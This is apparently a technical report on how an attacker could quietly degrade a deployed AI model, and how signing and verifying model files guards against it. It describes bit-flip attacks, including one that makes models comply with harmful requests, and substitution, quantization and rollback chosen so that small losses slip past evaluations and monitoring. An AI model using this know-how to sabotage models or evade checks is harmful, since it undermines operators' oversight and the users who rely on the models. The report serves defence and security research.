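Bit flips chosen by an attacker can cause modest losses, at least when the attacker is trying to preserve the model's other abilities. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues ran PrisonBreak, an attack that flips bits to make a model comply with harmful requests. As a side effect, it lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2.5 to 8.1 points for the 8-bit versions of four of their five models. The effect on the 4-bit versions was less consistent, and one of them gained 4.2 points on GSM8K.

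### Other ways to lose a point or two

An attacker who can replace files has simpler options than flipping bits, such as adding noise. Whether this raises loss sharply, as Banerjee and Aarne expect, depends on the amount of noise. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) added noise during the training of image models, aiming for a small loss. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 points, with an average of 1.4. Training remained stable throughout.

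Heavier quantization causes losses of a similar size and takes no special skill. Going from full precision to 8 bits lowered the scores of the four image models of Rakin and colleagues by between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Going from 8 to 4 bits usually causes a larger loss. Before attacking their five language models, Xu and colleagues tested the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each on three benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored lower in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the median loss was 2.6 points. The largest loss was 14.3 points, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, although the same model gained 0.2 points on DROP, a reading test. A supplier who secretly switched from 8 to 4 bits could therefore cause a loss that is intolerable for some customers, even if others never notice it.

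Substituting a smaller model from the same family can have an equally uneven effect. Galil and colleagues list baseline ImageNet accuracies of 83.8% for the "base" version of the image model ConvNeXt, 83.1% for the "small" version and 82.1% for the "tiny" version. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, replacing the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would lower the score by 5.9 points on DROP and 8.6 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It would raise the score by 6.6 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, so a customer who tested only mathematics would take the substitution for an upgrade.

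Three further routes have no typical loss that would carry over from one model to another:

- Pruning means setting some weights to zero, usually to make a model smaller or faster. The damage depends on how many weights the attacker removes and how sensitive they are.
- With an earlier checkpoint, the loss depends on how much the model still had to learn. An insider with the developer's evaluation records could look up each checkpoint's score and choose one that was slightly worse.
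- A configuration change can have almost any effect. A wrong number of layers will probably stop the model from loading, while wrong spacing in a chat template may do only slight damage, as Raschka noted.

### Can an attacker choose the size of the loss?

An attacker can aim for a small loss, but nobody in these experiments set a target, such as 1.5 points, and then hit it. Rahaman and colleagues came closest with their noise experiment, but they assumed an attacker who could not see the model's test accuracy, so the loss varied. With identical noise settings, ResNet-18 lost 0.1 points on one image dataset and 1.8 on another.

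Bit flips are even harder to control. Galil and colleagues list the accuracy of 48 image models after each of ten chosen flips. EfficientNet-B4 started at 82.8% and had lost about 1.3 points after four flips, which would count as subtle degradation. It still scored 75.0% after nine flips, but the tenth reduced its accuracy to 1.8%. Another model, MobileNet-V2, lost 22% of its accuracy at the first flip and nearly all of it at the second, so its loss was never small. An attacker who wanted to stop at a one-point loss would have to test the model after every flip.

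Levy and colleagues found that losses rose more steadily when they kept every altered weight within its original range. Their VGG model lost nothing measurable after one flip, 19% of its accuracy after 15, 29% after 35 and 84% after 70. Some number of flips between one and 15 might cause a loss of one or two points, but they didn't test any number in that range.

Damage confined to one kind of input may be easier to control. Rahaman and colleagues divided images into 40 groups by similarity and made models misclassify 96% to 100% of one group as a category the attacker chose. Accuracy on the other groups fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. If the chosen group makes up a fortieth of the test, it can lower overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At the factory, such an attack could send nearly every report about one type of pump to the wrong department while barely changing the overall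 score.

Substitution gives the attacker the most control over the size of the loss, because they can measure several finished models in advance and pick one. The victim's loss may still differ from the measured one if the victim's questions don't resemble the attacker's test, and the Llama comparison suggests that the difference can be large.

Much of the research on bit flips reports few small losses, but this is weak evidence of how hard they are to cause, because the goal was to destroy the model with as few flips as possible. Rakin and colleagues counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%. *SANAI* (2026) reports that unprotected language models collapsed at every random error rate tested, so no rate was low enough to reveal a small loss. *GPUBreach* (2026) claims "stealthy" degradation through altered GPU software, but accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to 0.1%.

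The table below brings the measurements together. The last column assumes that someone recorded a hash of every file in the approved model.

| Type of change | Typical or measured loss | Does a file hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips in 8-bit weights | Under 1 point after 100 flips (ResNet-18); rare collapses at much higher numbers | Yes in the stored file; no if only the copy in memory changes |
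| Random flip of a highest exponent bit | From nothing to collapse | Same as above |
| Chosen flips | Usually collapse; 1.3 points after four flips in EfficientNet-B4 | Same as above |
| Noise added during training | 0.1 to 2.9 points, average 1.4 (image models) | No, because the developer records the hash afterwards |
| Noise added to finished weights | Up to 0.2 points at 5% noise (small digit reader) | Yes |
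| 8-bit weights instead of full precision | 0.2 to 0.4 points (image models) | Yes |
| 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit | Median 2.6 points; from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 14.3 (language models) | Yes |
| Pruning | Depends on how many weights, and which | Yes |
| Earlier checkpoint | Depends on how early | Yes, though it may match the developer's record for that checkpoint |
| Smaller sibling model | 0.7 points (ConvNeXt); from a gain of 6.6 to a loss of 8.6 (Llama) | Yes |
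| Altered configuration or chat template | From nothing to failure | Yes for the edited file; no for separately stored weights |
| Altered GPU software | Collapse to 0.1% (image models) | No |

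## Why a small loss goes unnoticed

Companies sometimes degrade their own models by accident. These cases give a rough idea of how long a deliberate loss could last, because staff would rely on much the same tests and user reports to find it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two such cases.

### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that handled much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

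About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

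A second bug, on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. The third appeared when new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in the software that translates programs for one type of chip. The fault sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. Whether this happened depended on which calculations ran before it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

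Users began complaining in early August, but the company couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished rolling it out on its own platforms on 16 September.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks before a change, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the bugs. The evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine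 change.

The company doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they were ten percentage points less accurate, average accuracy across all Sonnet 4 requests fell by only 0.08 points in early August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who connected their own programs directly to the models were unaffected.

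On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium, and a message in the program explained the change. Users disliked it, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also discarded the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it was doing things and repeated itself. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

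The third change added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The sentence instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss, and the change was released on 16 April. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested. This is the only loss quantified in the account, and the effect on users' work could have been larger or smaller. An attacker who could edit the system prompt could add a similar sentence, and it would look like an attempt to save money.

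| Accidental change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely words in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most likely word dropped (Haiku 3.5) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
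| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

A deliberate loss could last longer than the accidental ones in the table. Anthropic's engineers could look for the cause in a list of their own recent changes, but a tamperer's change wouldn't be on such a list. Anthropic also had millions of users who could complain, while the factory has a few dozen staff. And the table includes only losses that somebody found. But an attacker may leave traces of the break-in that an honest mistake would not. A month seems a reasonable guess for how long a small loss would go unnoticed at a large, well-staffed company, and it could easily be longer at a factory.

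### Identical models, different answers

Two untouched copies of a model often answer the same question differently, so a difference between two copies' answers does not prove that one was tampered with.

Many services choose words partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero turns this off, so the model always picks the most likely next token. Answers can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest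 of the answer continues from a different word.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on test scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 runs, a measure of how far a typical score lies from the average.

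| Model | 30 competition problems, 16-bit | 500 mathematics problems, 16-bit | 500 mathematics problems, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 0.23 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 0.13 points |

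The middle column is a better guide than the 9-point figure, which comes from a test of 30 problems where each answer is worth 3.3 points. If the manufacturer tests the reference model on one type of GPU and its own copy on another, identical files could easily score a point apart. In a single run, a real loss of 1.5 points would be hard to distinguish from this variation. Calculating at 32-bit precision removes most of the variation but takes more computing power.

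Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the way a GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave exactly the same result each time. It attributes the change to batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. If that is right, an investigator who tests a server when it is quiet may get consistent answers that differ from the ones users got when it was busy.

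Thinking Machines also asked a large model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. A provider can therefore remove this variation, which can hide a small loss, but the model runs more slowly. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of that software took 42 seconds instead of 26. Many people don't realise that they need such software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that teams rerun evaluations and regression tests after each change, still assuming that the same prompt gives the same output.

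### Scores that move for harmless reasons

The variation is larger when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents to fix real software faults. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

A model's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, when it had unlimited memory and processing power than when the system strictly enforced each task's limits. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless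 the set-ups match. Someone who followed that advice when checking for tampering would dismiss nearly every loss this report covers.

Maintainers also correct the tests. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. The corrected version raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. Suppose a correction like this should add 5.5 points to a model's score, but tampering in the same week removes 1.5. The team sees a gain of 4 points and has no reason to investigate. To see the loss, it would have to run the old and new versions of the model on the same version of the test.

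### Complaints and recovery

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed a problem before the evaluations showed it. By April 2026 some had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses.

But people also complain when nobody has found a fault. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote that Claude had become harder to work with over a few weeks and often misread the purpose of a request. The cause could be a bug, the style of a new model or a change in what Grush expected. A company can't fully investigate every such report, but if it waits until the reports become frequent and persistent, as Anthropic did in August 2025, it loses weeks.

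Complaints would help the factory even less. The degraded copy adds only 15 errors a day to the reference model's 150 or so, and the daily total would typically vary by about 11 in either direction by chance. If the extra errors are spread evenly across five departments, each one receives three more misrouted reports a day.

Complaints are also less likely when the model repairs its own mistakes. A programming agent that writes a faulty line may run the program, see the error and correct it. A benchmark that checks only the finished program counts this as a success, although the agent took longer and used more tokens. Measuring time and token use can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the score. The factory's sorting model gives one answer per report and cannot correct it afterward, so an accuracy test should be more sensitive to a small loss there than in an agent.

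### Chips that calculate wrongly

A defective chip can produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored model training at ByteDance. Only three caused a visible failure. That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the monitoring software checked only a sample of some calculations, and other methods found one more faulty GPU.

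Google estimates that about one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts results (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*), and Meta (2025) gives a similar rate for its own devices. Among the AI chips that Google already knew to be defective, the median rate was one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking, or about one every six weeks, so a short test would almost certainly miss such a chip. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs and that 40% of the faults appeared only around a year after installation.

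Faulty chips make tampering harder to diagnose because they can make a server give wrong answers even when every file on it matches its hash. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they considered the hardware. They would presumably suspect sabotage even later, which may help explain why the alleged attacks on the company's Goku project lasted so long.

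A typical defective chip is a poor explanation for a steady loss of 1.5 points, because one wrong output every six weeks would change hardly any answers. Some chips are much worse, and the worst that Zheng and colleagues studied got the same workload wrong every time it ran. If the loss persists on only one machine after staff reload the model from a clean copy, hardware becomes a much more likely cause.

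### Losses that disappear in an average

When a loss affects only a few devices or one type of question, the drop in the overall score is simple to calculate:

overall loss = share affected × loss within that share

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 devices, each sorting 1,000 reports a day, and someone has altered 100 of the devices, lowering their accuracy by 5 percentage points. Those devices make 5,000 extra errors a day. But they are only 1% of the fleet, so its average accuracy falls by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points, from 85% to 84.95%. A dashboard that rounds to whole percentages shows 85% before and after.

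The same calculation applies to languages and tasks. These examples are invented:

| What the attacker degrades | Share of all reports | Loss in that share | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device in 100 | 1% | 5 points | 0.05 points |
| Reports about one type of pump | 0.5% | 80 points | 0.4 points |
| Reports in Portuguese | 2% | 50 points | 1 point |
| All reports | 100% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

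In the Portuguese example, 20 of the private benchmark's 1,000 questions are in Portuguese. The reference model gets 17 of them right and the altered copy gets seven. A Portuguese-speaking technician would find the altered copy nearly useless, but the total score falls only from 850 to 840, and a change of GPU could cause the same difference.

Reporting a separate score for each device, language and task would expose many of these losses, but each score would then rest on fewer questions. With 20 questions in Portuguese, one answer is worth 5 points, so the manufacturer would spot the collapse in the table but could easily miss a loss of 5 points. It would need many more questions to detect a small loss.

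### What happens when a failure is obvious

On 16 June 2026, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the failure rate reached about 10%. Anthropic announced an investigation on its status page six minutes later (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). Most models had recovered by 18:00, and the last by 19:20.

The misrouting of August 2025 affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but the model still answered them. A monitoring program can count failed requests without analyzing their content, but to count bad answers it needs correct ones for comparison, and nobody has written those down for most live requests.

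An obvious failure also prompts a search for the culprit, as Wang's deletion command did, but staff often restore the previous version first. If that version is clean, restoring it removes an attacker's change to the model files before anyone knows there was an attack.

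## Recording and signing the approved model

Restoring an earlier version helps only if somebody can tell which version is clean. The developer therefore has to record exactly which files it approved, in a form that outsiders can check and an attacker cannot forge. Checking files against this record also reveals changes far too small for an accuracy test to detect.

The procedure has seven steps:

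1. Freeze the artifact. The developer copies the final files to read-only storage and runs the approval tests on that copy. If someone then fixes a line break in the chat template, the tests no longer apply and the developer has to repeat them.
2. Hash every file, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any adapters.
3. List the file names and hashes in a manifest.
4. Sign the manifest.
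5. Publish the signature with the model, and publish the signer's identity or public key somewhere else.
6. Verify before every load. The user checks the signature and the signer, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.
7. Refuse to load the model if any check fails, or if a file is missing or an extra one has appeared.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. A second signature at publication is still worthwhile. Users should verify a model as soon as they download it, and ideally again just before the software loads it into memory.

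Step 7 needs planning in a factory. If a device refuses its only copy of the model, the production line stops, and the technician on duty has a strong reason to switch off the check. The device should therefore keep the last copy that passed and set the rejected one aside as evidence. The same check can enforce other rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that refused a correctly signed model because of its licence.

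### A manifest with one changed bit

The table shows a manifest for the manufacturer's seven-billion-weight model. The hashes are invented and cut to eight characters; real SHA-256 hashes have 64. The last column shows the result of flipping the lowest fraction bit of one weight, which changes the weight from 0.75 to 0.754.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
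| config.json | 7c1e04ab | 7c1e04ab |
| tokenizer.json | e95b3d10 | e95b3d10 |
| chat_template.jinja | 20fa86c7 | 20fa86c7 |
| weights-1.safetensors | b3d7719e | b3d7719e |
| weights-2.safetensors | 58c20fe4 | d10e6b93 |
| Whole manifest | 4af19d62 | 91b7c035 |

After the change, the second weights file is the same size and loads normally, and the model probably gives the same answers. But the file's hash is completely different, and the hash of a manifest that listed it would be too.

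If the attacker changes a model file but not the signed manifest, the file's hash won't match the one in the manifest. If they also put the new hash in the manifest, the developer's signature will no longer be valid. They can then sign the new manifest with their own key, so that the hashes and the signature are both valid but the signature isn't the developer's. Users can catch this only if they know in advance whose signature to expect, so the signing tool described below has no default setting for verification and requires them to specify the expected signer.

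### The OpenSSF format

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for recording and signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole manifest, and therefore the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every file would still pass its signature check.

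The signature is stored in a small separate file, usually called model.sig, so signing leaves the model's own files unchanged. The signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, a list of file paths and hashes. An envelope around the manifest adds the cryptographic signature. The outermost layer, called a Sigstore bundle, adds the material needed to check the signature, which may be a public key, a chain of certificates or a certificate with a log entry.

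Red Hat demonstrated the tool on IBM's language model Granite 3.2 by signing the model, deleting config.json and verifying the model again. Verification failed with a "Signature mismatch", although the weights were unchanged.

By default, the tool excludes files used by the version-control program Git, and users can exclude others. The signature doesn't protect excluded files, so the list of exclusions should be short and the same on every machine.

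Hashing is fast enough to repeat every time the model is loaded. Sigstore, the project that maintains the tool, reports that an early version verified a 14-gigabyte model in 1.8 seconds. That is nearly 8 gigabytes a second, faster than many disks can read. A factory device that reads 500 megabytes a second would take about seven seconds to check the 3.5-gigabyte quantized model.

CoSAI would like signed statements to include not only hashes but also information such as the steps and inputs that produced the model or its score on a named benchmark. If a signed statement said that the reference model got 850 of 1,000 questions right, the manufacturer could compare that score with its own result. The OMS announcement left such fields for later, so developers who want to sign a score now can put it in a file inside the artifact, where the manifest will cover it.

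### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the signer choose how to prove who they are.

| Method | What the signer has to protect | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | A private key, for as long as anyone relies on it | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key, and the certificate authority that vouches for it | The authority's root certificate |
| Sigstore | A login account or an automated build job | The expected identity and login service, and Sigstore's own root keys |

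Sigstore was designed so that signers don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. It works as follows:

1. The signer logs in with an account from a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming their identity. An automated build job can obtain a token too.
2. The signing tool creates a new key pair for this one signature.
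3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the event in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.
6. The tool puts the certificate and proof of the log entry into the bundle.

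When someone verifies the model a year later, the certificate will have expired long ago. This does not invalidate the signature, because the log entry shows that the signing took place during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

The log also helps the signer, because an entry under the developer's identity that nobody there made shows that someone else is signing in its name. The log records unauthorized signatures without blocking them, and the record is useful only if someone is watching. Sigstore's announcement therefore goes too far in saying that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

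A recently discovered flaw defeated the ten-minute limit. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, explains that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed signature was valid for every message. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker who had stolen a single login token could keep signing new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Machines that still verify Sigstore signatures with older software may remain exposed, and offline machines are the most likely to have been overlooked.

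Certificates suit a company that ships devices because the devices trust the company's root certificate, so it can replace a signing key without visiting each one. Certificates also let the company keep its signings out of a public log, although a private Sigstore installation would do the same. The main risk comes from the certificate authority. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered private keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra, one of which was the number 4. A verifier should therefore accept certificates only from the authority that the model's maker uses.

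Sigstore is usually the better choice for an open project, because volunteers come and go and would otherwise have to share a private key or pass it on. But users then rely on names to identify the signer. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could publish new versions of other people's JavaScript packages, because the registry identified repositories by name and not by permanent ID number. Sigstore identities for GitHub build jobs also contain the project's name, so a project that renames itself should keep control of its old name.

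A plain key pair is enough for an offline factory, since its devices need only a public key, which technicians can install with the software. Sigstore signatures also work offline, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, but the factory would have to bring in updated root keys and software from time to time. A sensible compromise is to verify the developer's signature on a connected computer and then sign the same files again with the factory's own key, so that the devices check only the factory's signature. Mikhalev used a similar arrangement, moving everything into the isolated network as one signed file.

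### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance. If someone degraded the model before approval, the developer would unknowingly sign the degraded version.

The signer may also be dishonest or have lost control of the signing process. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process with valid signed statements of origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no signed statements. The signatures didn't stop the first batch, but the difference helped investigators work out how the attackers had released each one.

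Finally, the signature applies to the files that the user checked, and the model in memory may differ from them, as may have happened in the alleged sabotage of T5 at ByteDance. Detecting this requires checks on the running model. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard that would release weights only to approved hardware, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

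### Five failures and their remedies

An attacker who steals a private key can sign anything, and users cannot tell those signatures from the owner's. The OMS tool lets the signer keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it. An attacker who controls the connected computer could still make the device sign, so a second person should have to approve each signature. Limiting what each key can do also helps. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains how The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software safely, splits the work among several keys. The key that has to stay online can confirm only that the list of files is still current. Changing a file on the list takes a different key, which the owner can keep offline, and changing which keys users trust takes several more.

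If a plain signing key is stolen, the signatures alone don't show which models the developer signed and which the thief signed, because the thief can put any date on a signature. The developer needs its own dated list of every manifest it has signed. It can then sign the genuine ones again with a new key and tell users to reject the old key. A public log provides such a list automatically.

An attacker who can replace a model file can often also replace a hash or public key stored beside it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, signature and certificate from NGC, the company's model catalogue. Someone who controlled NGC could replace all three, and a user following the instructions for the first time would still see "Verification succeeded". Users can guard against this by getting the key from a separate source, or by keeping the copy from an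 earlier download and investigating if the key ever changes. IBM hosts its models on Hugging Face but publishes the identity that users should expect separately, in *Signature verification* on its own website.

Version labels are unreliable because their owners can move them to different images. Container registries commonly use the label "latest" for the newest image, and the examples in Red Hat's *rh-model-signing* sign and verify a model under that label. If the factory verifies "latest" on Monday and a server downloads "latest" on Tuesday, the server may run an image that nobody at the factory has checked. Staff should look up the label once, record the image's hash and use that hash everywhere from then on.

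Rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an older signed model, is perhaps the best way to cause a small loss because it requires no signing key. Suppose version 2 of the factory's model is 83.5% accurate and version 3 is 85% accurate, and the developer signed both. An attacker who reinstalls version 2 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and the signature is still valid. Each device should store the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower. Each model's version number has to be in a signed file, or the attacker could change it. If staff need to return to version 2, they can sign it again as version 4.

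A related attack keeps the device on version 2 by hiding version 3 from it. TUF counters this by putting an expiry date on the signed statement that the current list is up to date, so a device that stops receiving new statements will detect that its last one has expired. In an offline factory, someone has to deliver those statements. If each statement is valid for a month, a forgotten visit would at worst raise an alarm, provided the device keeps running its verified copy in the meantime.

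The last failure is checking the file too early. A script may verify the download and then unpack it, convert it or copy it to a shared cache, where any program with write permission can alter it before the server loads it. The check has to come after the last step that writes the file, and the storage should be read-only from then on. It is safer still for the program to read the file into memory once, then hash and load those same bytes, so that swapping the file between the check and the load has no effect.

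### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC since March 2025 and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, IBM signs every checkpoint of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though it still describes signing as experimental in its instructions. Red Hat signs at least some of the container images it uses to distribute Granite models.

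OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google and the model hub Kaggle, in which the hub automatically signed each model during upload, under the uploader's account. This would cover uploaders who would never run a signing tool themselves. It wouldn't catch a model altered before the upload, and a thief using a stolen account would get the same signature as the owner.

The software is still at an early stage. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which IBM tells its users to install, is labelled "alpha". Red Hat's edition is a technology preview. PyPI (2026), the main registry for Python software, dates it to 27 April 2026.

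No one seems to have published the share of models that are signed. Even 1% of the almost 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 would be about 33,000, and only a handful of companies are known to sign their models. Commit signing, in which programmers sign their code changes, offers a rough comparison. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of nearly 400,000 code changes that users had submitted themselves. Commit signing is much older and better known than OMS, so the share of signed models is very probably lower.

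Even less is known about how often users verify signatures. NVIDIA and IBM both expect users to install a separate program and run it themselves, and neither has published how many do. Software registries have also had trouble getting people to use signatures. Nesbitt notes that the Ruby registry's own guide describes its older signing system as rarely used. The installer checks those signatures only if the user asks it to.

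Most hubs rely on safeguards other than signing. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face scans for malware and that PyTorch Hub documents no security measures.

### How much of the problem does signing solve?

Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the OMS project, calls signing a model at training and verifying it at every use "the simplest solution" to securing models. The case for this view is strong because most of the changes that cause small losses alter a file. A signature check finds all of these in seconds, without any test questions, whether the loss is 50 points or a tenth of a point. It also removes the need to trust the hub, even after an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

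Signing the whole artifact would also protect the templates and other files around the weights, which attackers already use. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files and states that it would fail if the developer signed everything and the user verified it at run time. The paper adds that people who share models on open hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates and configuration files as code they can keep editing.

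The case against signing is that it protects the files that are easiest to protect. None of the six accidental performance losses at Anthropic came from an altered model file, and someone could also cause a loss deliberately without invalidating any signature. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so they cannot check the signatures.

Most people who download a model run a volunteer's quantized copy, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly under the paper's protocol. A volunteer's own signature on the copy would show only who made it.

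A company that controls the whole route from approval to device can sign the exact 4-bit file it tested, and has little reason not to. A manufacturer that downloads a volunteer's version of the model can sign that file after testing it and detect any later change, but the signature can't show whether the volunteer had already made the model worse.

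## Keeping trust through conversion, quantization and fine-tuning

Every authorised conversion or fine-tuning changes the model's hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the quantized copy that the factory runs. An attacker can use this to hide a harmful change among billions of expected ones.

CoSAI tells anyone who quantizes or fine-tunes a model to sign the result, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer can put a valid signature on a tampered file. Someone still has to show that the new file comes from the approved model. The strongest evidence is repeating the conversion and getting the same hash. A signed record of the conversion is weaker, and a comparison of the weights is weaker still.

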